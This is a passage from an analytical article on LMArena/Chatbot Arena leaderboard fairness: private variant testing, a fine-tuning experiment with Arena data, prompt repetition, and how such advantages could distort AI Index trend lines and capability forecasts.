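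Arena's April 2026 policy drops this threshold. Any model that collected its votes before release now has a "preliminary" score until it has enough fresh votes, even if it was the provider's only variant. The policy no longer specifies how many votes are enough.

Fresh votes remove the luck immediately only if LMArena stops counting the votes from private testing. Hays and colleagues' claim that providers can't benefit from noise in private tests depends on this condition. Neither version of the rule specifies what happens to the test votes. If LMArena keeps them, 2,000 fresh votes would halve an initial error of 17 points, and 8,000 would reduce it to between 3 and 4 points.

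The label also does not show how many variants a provider tried. Under the 2026 policy, LMArena shares the results of private tests only with the provider, which may withdraw a variant before its score stabilizes. By contrast, once LMArena starts testing a public model, it completes the test and publishes the score.

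## Whether access to the data raises scores, and what that does to trend lines

Singh and colleagues also tried to measure how much a provider gains by training its models on data from Chatbot Arena.

### The training experiment

Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a seven-billion-parameter base model from Cohere's Command family, training them further on example prompts and answers. Samples from Chatbot Arena battles made up none of the examples for the first copy, 30% for the second and 70% for the third. The rest came from Cohere's own collection, which covers instruction following, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. Each copy trained for 1,300 steps of 128 examples, or about 166,000 in all. That included about 50,000 examples from Chatbot Arena for the second copy and about 116,000 for the third.

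The researchers tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged each answer against one from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model of similar size. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Chatbot Arena data in the mix | Win rate against Llama | Same result in points | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | −205 | 66.5% |
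| 30% | 42.7% | −51 | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | −1 | 65.9% |

The paper's figure of 112% is the relative rise from 23.5% to 49.9%. The points in the table are not in the paper, and were calculated from the win rates with the formula for Arena scores. The total gain is about 204 points, three quarters of which came with the first 50,000 examples. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so the first increase is far too large to be chance, but the second is only slightly larger than the margin.

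LMArena objected that ArenaHard, which uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge instead of human votes, doesn't represent Chatbot Arena. Singh and colleagues defend it by citing a 98.6% correlation between its rankings and those of the site. But that correlation comes from comparing a range of existing models, so it doesn't guarantee that training which raises a model's ArenaHard score will raise its Arena score by the same amount, especially if the training teaches habits that an AI judge rates more highly than people do. The experiment makes it likely that Chatbot Arena data helps a small model on the site, but it doesn't establish by how much.

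The evidence for overfitting is weaker. Singh and colleagues argue from the MMLU results that the gains don't carry over to other tasks. But MMLU mostly tests what a model knows, and training on better examples of conversation from any source might not change its score. Open-ended prompts from outside Chatbot Arena would have been a more informative test. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of familiar prompts from the effect of the answers paired with them, since changing the training mix changes both.

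The result is even harder to apply to OpenAI or Google. Their own chatbots give them huge numbers of conversations, from which their models may already have learned much of what Cohere's model learned from battles. Their rivals also have access to some Arena data, so a large provider's advantage is in having much more of it. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* announced the release of 140,000 conversations in July 2025, nearly three times the number of examples that produced most of the gain in the experiment.

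Singh and colleagues think their experiment understates the effect, because some proprietary providers may have trained on five to ten times as much Chatbot Arena data as the experiment used. A provider can also use the prompts without training on them directly, for instance to decide how to weight other data or to write similar prompts. Other chat logs may be an imperfect substitute, because the site's prompts are unusual. One sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The researchers think providers probably use the data in these ways, but they have no direct evidence.

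### How well old prompts predict new ones

The data would be especially valuable if visitors kept asking the same things. Singh and colleagues looked for repetition in the single-turn conversations from Cohere's API logs. Removing duplicates cut the number of prompts by about 20% on average, with a peak of 26.5% in March 2025. Cohere may have caused part of that peak, because it had several variants on the site that month and a battle between two of them would have logged the same prompt twice.

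Repetition from one month to the next matters more for prediction. About 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting very close matches.

LMArena's earlier *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* studied the same question with more data. It examined 355,575 battles from May to December 2024 and found that about 75% of each day's prompts were unlike any prompt from an earlier day. Many of the repeats were greetings, which made up 2.1% of the data, or well-known puzzles such as how many r's there are in "strawberry". Others came from people who entered the same prompt for several pairs of models on one day.

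These results are compatible, and by either measure most prompts are new. Arena used a looser definition of similarity and compared each prompt with months of earlier ones, so it found more repetition than Cohere did between two consecutive months. A provider with more traffic than Cohere would also have found more exact matches.

Suppose that 7.3% of a month's prompts are exact repeats and that a provider, having seen them, wins 60% of those battles instead of half. Its overall win rate would rise by roughly 0.7 percentage points, which would add about 5 points to its Arena score. Winning all of those battles would add about 25. LMArena has since reduced this opportunity. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, from July 2025 it has kept only a limited number of votes on the most frequent prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes.

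Knowing what kinds of prompts to expect probably helps a provider more than having seen the exact prompts. The mix of prompts changes quickly. Russian prompts rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, while Chinese ones fell from 16.4% in March 2024 to 6.2% in January 2025. A provider with its own API sees such changes as they happen.

### The case for releasing everything

Dominguez-Olmedo argues that providers should be free to learn from Arena data as long as they all have it. The argument depends on the difference between training on the test set and training on the test task. A model trained on the test set has seen the questions, so its score is weak evidence of its ability. Training on the test task means practising the same kind of question, which can be a legitimate way to build a model that people like. It makes a ranking unfair only if some providers can practise much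 more than others. Large laboratories could still collect preference data elsewhere, but Dominguez-Olmedo expects this to add little once everyone has the full set. The diminishing returns in Cohere's experiment give this some support.

Even after a full release of the data, providers with their own APIs would still see new prompts first. Smaller providers might not be able to afford to train on millions of conversations, and publishing every conversation would expose more of what visitors wrote. The most important objection is that a fairer ranking could become less informative. If every provider tuned its models to Chatbot Arena, their scores would be comparable but might be a weaker guide to how the models perform elsewhere. Dominguez-Olmedo considers this pressure to tune useful, because it would make people consider how much they care who is at the top.

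### Who leads

An advantage from data or private testing affects a ranking differently from a trend. A published score can be written as

published score = score without the advantage + advantage

A constant advantage of 20 points puts all of a provider's models 20 points too high but doesn't change the slope of the line through them. An advantage that grows from zero to 20 points over two years adds 10 points a year to the slope.

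Even a constant advantage can decide who comes first. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the rankings on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first in the week to 6 September 2026 with 1507 points, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 tenth with 1492. Both scores had a margin of error of 5 points. With a 15-point lead, the first model would beat the tenth in about 52 battles out of 100. Losing 10 points would put the leader in sixth place, and losing 20 would put it outside the top ten. Private testing alone could plausibly give a model an advantage of this size.

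A small change in score can also move a model many places. IT之家 reported that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max entered in fifth place with 1496 points at the start of August. Five weeks later its score had fallen to 1480 and it ranked 22nd, partly because new models had entered above it. The top ten was somewhat more spread out by the week to 22 November, when IT之家 listed first place at 1527 and tenth at 1501.

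Past access to data doesn't determine the rankings by itself. OpenAI had the largest estimated share of the data up to April 2025, but it had no model in the overall top ten in either the September or the November 2026 week. Anthropic, with a much smaller share, had seven of the ten places in September and six in November.

### Gaps between groups of models

The best-known trends built on Arena scores come from the annual AI Index, published by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). In the *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026), the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model falls from 174 points in May 2023 to 7 in August 2024, then grows to 49 by March 2026. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 5 points in February 2025 and by 39 in March 2026. In May 2023 the lead had been more than 300 points, based on scores that Fortune (2026) quotes from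 the same report.

The following comparison shows how much of each change could come from a 20-point shift in one side's advantage over the other.

| Trend | Period | Change in points | Most that a 20-point shift could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top score | May 2023 to March 2026 | +181 | 11% |
| Closed lead over open-weight | May 2023 to August 2024 | −167 | 12% |
| Closed lead over open-weight | August 2024 to March 2026 | +42 | 48% |
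| US lead over China | May 2023 to February 2025 | more than −295 | 7% |
| US lead over China | February 2025 to March 2026 | +34 | 59% |

An effect of this size is therefore too small to account for the large early narrowing of the gap between proprietary and open models. A growing advantage for proprietary models would widen the gap and hide some of the progress of open models, so the advantage could produce a false narrowing only if it shrank.

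Meta's testing complicates this argument. The best open-weight model in August 2024 was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and Meta ran more private tests than any other company in early 2025. If it was already testing heavily in 2024, the open side had an advantage too, and the true gap that August was wider than 7 points. By March 2026 the best open-weight model was GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai. If GLM-5 had been tested less than Llama, the measured gap would have grown even if the quality of open models had kept pace. The reopening of the gap is therefore much less certain than the earlier narrowing.

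Differences in method can have just as large an effect. According to The Decoder, the 2025 edition of the AI Index gave the leading American model 1,385 points and the leading Chinese model 1,362 for February 2025, a gap of 23 points. The 2026 edition gives a gap of 5 points for the same month. It used scores exported in March 2026 with "style control", an adjustment for features such as the length and formatting of answers.

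The gap can also change quickly when a company releases a new model. It was 13 points at the start of August 2026 and 18 in early September. In the last full week of November, IT之家 reported Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 1527 and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, at 1488, a gap of 39 points.

Stanford HAI also gives the gaps as percentages, which are best ignored because only differences between Arena scores have meaning. A researcher can add any constant to all the scores. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), for example, centres them on zero before rescaling them. The 49-point lead of closed models is 3.4% of the open model's score of 1,454, but it would be 10.8% without the 1,000 points that LMArena adds for display. The Next Web (2026) also mixes units when it writes that the American lead "collapsed to 2.7%" from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in 2023,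 because the earlier figures are differences in benchmark results. A 39-point lead is easier to understand as winning 56 battles out of a hundred.

### The rate of progress

The top score rose by 181 points between May 2023 and March 2026, or about 64 points a year. At that gap, the top model of March 2026 would win 74% of its battles with the top model of May 2023. The average model improved faster at first. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) estimates that a typical model in the battles of August 2024 would score 78% against a typical one from May 2023. That is a gain of about 220 points in fifteen months, far more than private testing could produce.

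Training on Chatbot Arena data could account for a larger part of the rise. The leader in May 2023 was a version of GPT-4 from that March, before the site opened, so OpenAI could not have tuned it to the site's visitors, as providers could with every later leader. If all providers tune their models this way, the gaps between current models hardly change, but they all rise relative to the 2023 models, which makes the trend steeper. If the 204-point gain on ArenaHard applied in full to the largest models on the real site, it would explain the entire rise in the top score. This is very unlikely, given how much other data their makers have, but the scores alone can't show how much this training contributed.

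Models have also improved on tests that don't depend on votes, where writing in a style that Chatbot Arena's visitors enjoy can't raise their scores. Stanford HAI reports that the best models gained 30 percentage points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many academic fields. On OSWorld, where AI agents carry out tasks on a computer, accuracy rose from about 12% to 66.3%.

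Such tests have their own faults. One example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found signs that models had seen some of the solutions in training. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) cites this audit and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues) as evidence that rising scores don't demonstrate general capabilities. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* is about unequal treatment of providers, and it doesn't estimate how much of the rise over time is real. Flawed programming problems and a tuned chat style are also unrelated faults, so it would be a coincidence if they produced the same upward trend.

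A long trend line also needs old and new scores to be comparable. Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 battles among four models while the prompts shifted from one kind of task to another. Removing one model halfway through changed the final ranking, because that model's record came mostly from the earlier kind of task. The same effect could distort comparisons with models that left the site years ago.

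Real votes give some reassurance. Chen and colleagues followed 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. The share of votes calling both answers bad rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, but in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Voters became harder to please without changing their minds about which model was better. The study ends in August 2024, so it doesn't cover later changes on the site.

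LMArena has since changed its scoring method several times. In July 2025 it began giving less weight to models that appear often, and in September it began removing votes from people with anomalous voting patterns. Since May 2026 it has also counted votes from battles that it inserts into ordinary chats, where prompts tend to be longer and harder. A trend built from scores published on different dates would mix these methods. Stanford HAI's 2026 edition avoids this by taking all its scores from one export.

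Some forecasts of AI capabilities use Arena scores as an input. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) uses a straight line to predict a model's Arena score from its release date, then an S-shaped curve to predict its benchmark result from that score. In tests on 38 past models, the typical error for the leading ones was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for a forecast from the release date alone.

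A constant advantage shared by every model would not affect these forecasts, because the S-shaped curve would shift by the same amount. The forecasts could be too early if only the leading models had the advantage and the curve was also fitted to models without it. At 64 points a year, a 20-point advantage equals about four months of progress. If the advantage grew by 10 points a year, about a sixth of the slope would be spurious.

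Pimpale and colleagues predicted that by January 2026 the best agents would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified with simple tools and 87% with the best available tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, solved just over 77%.
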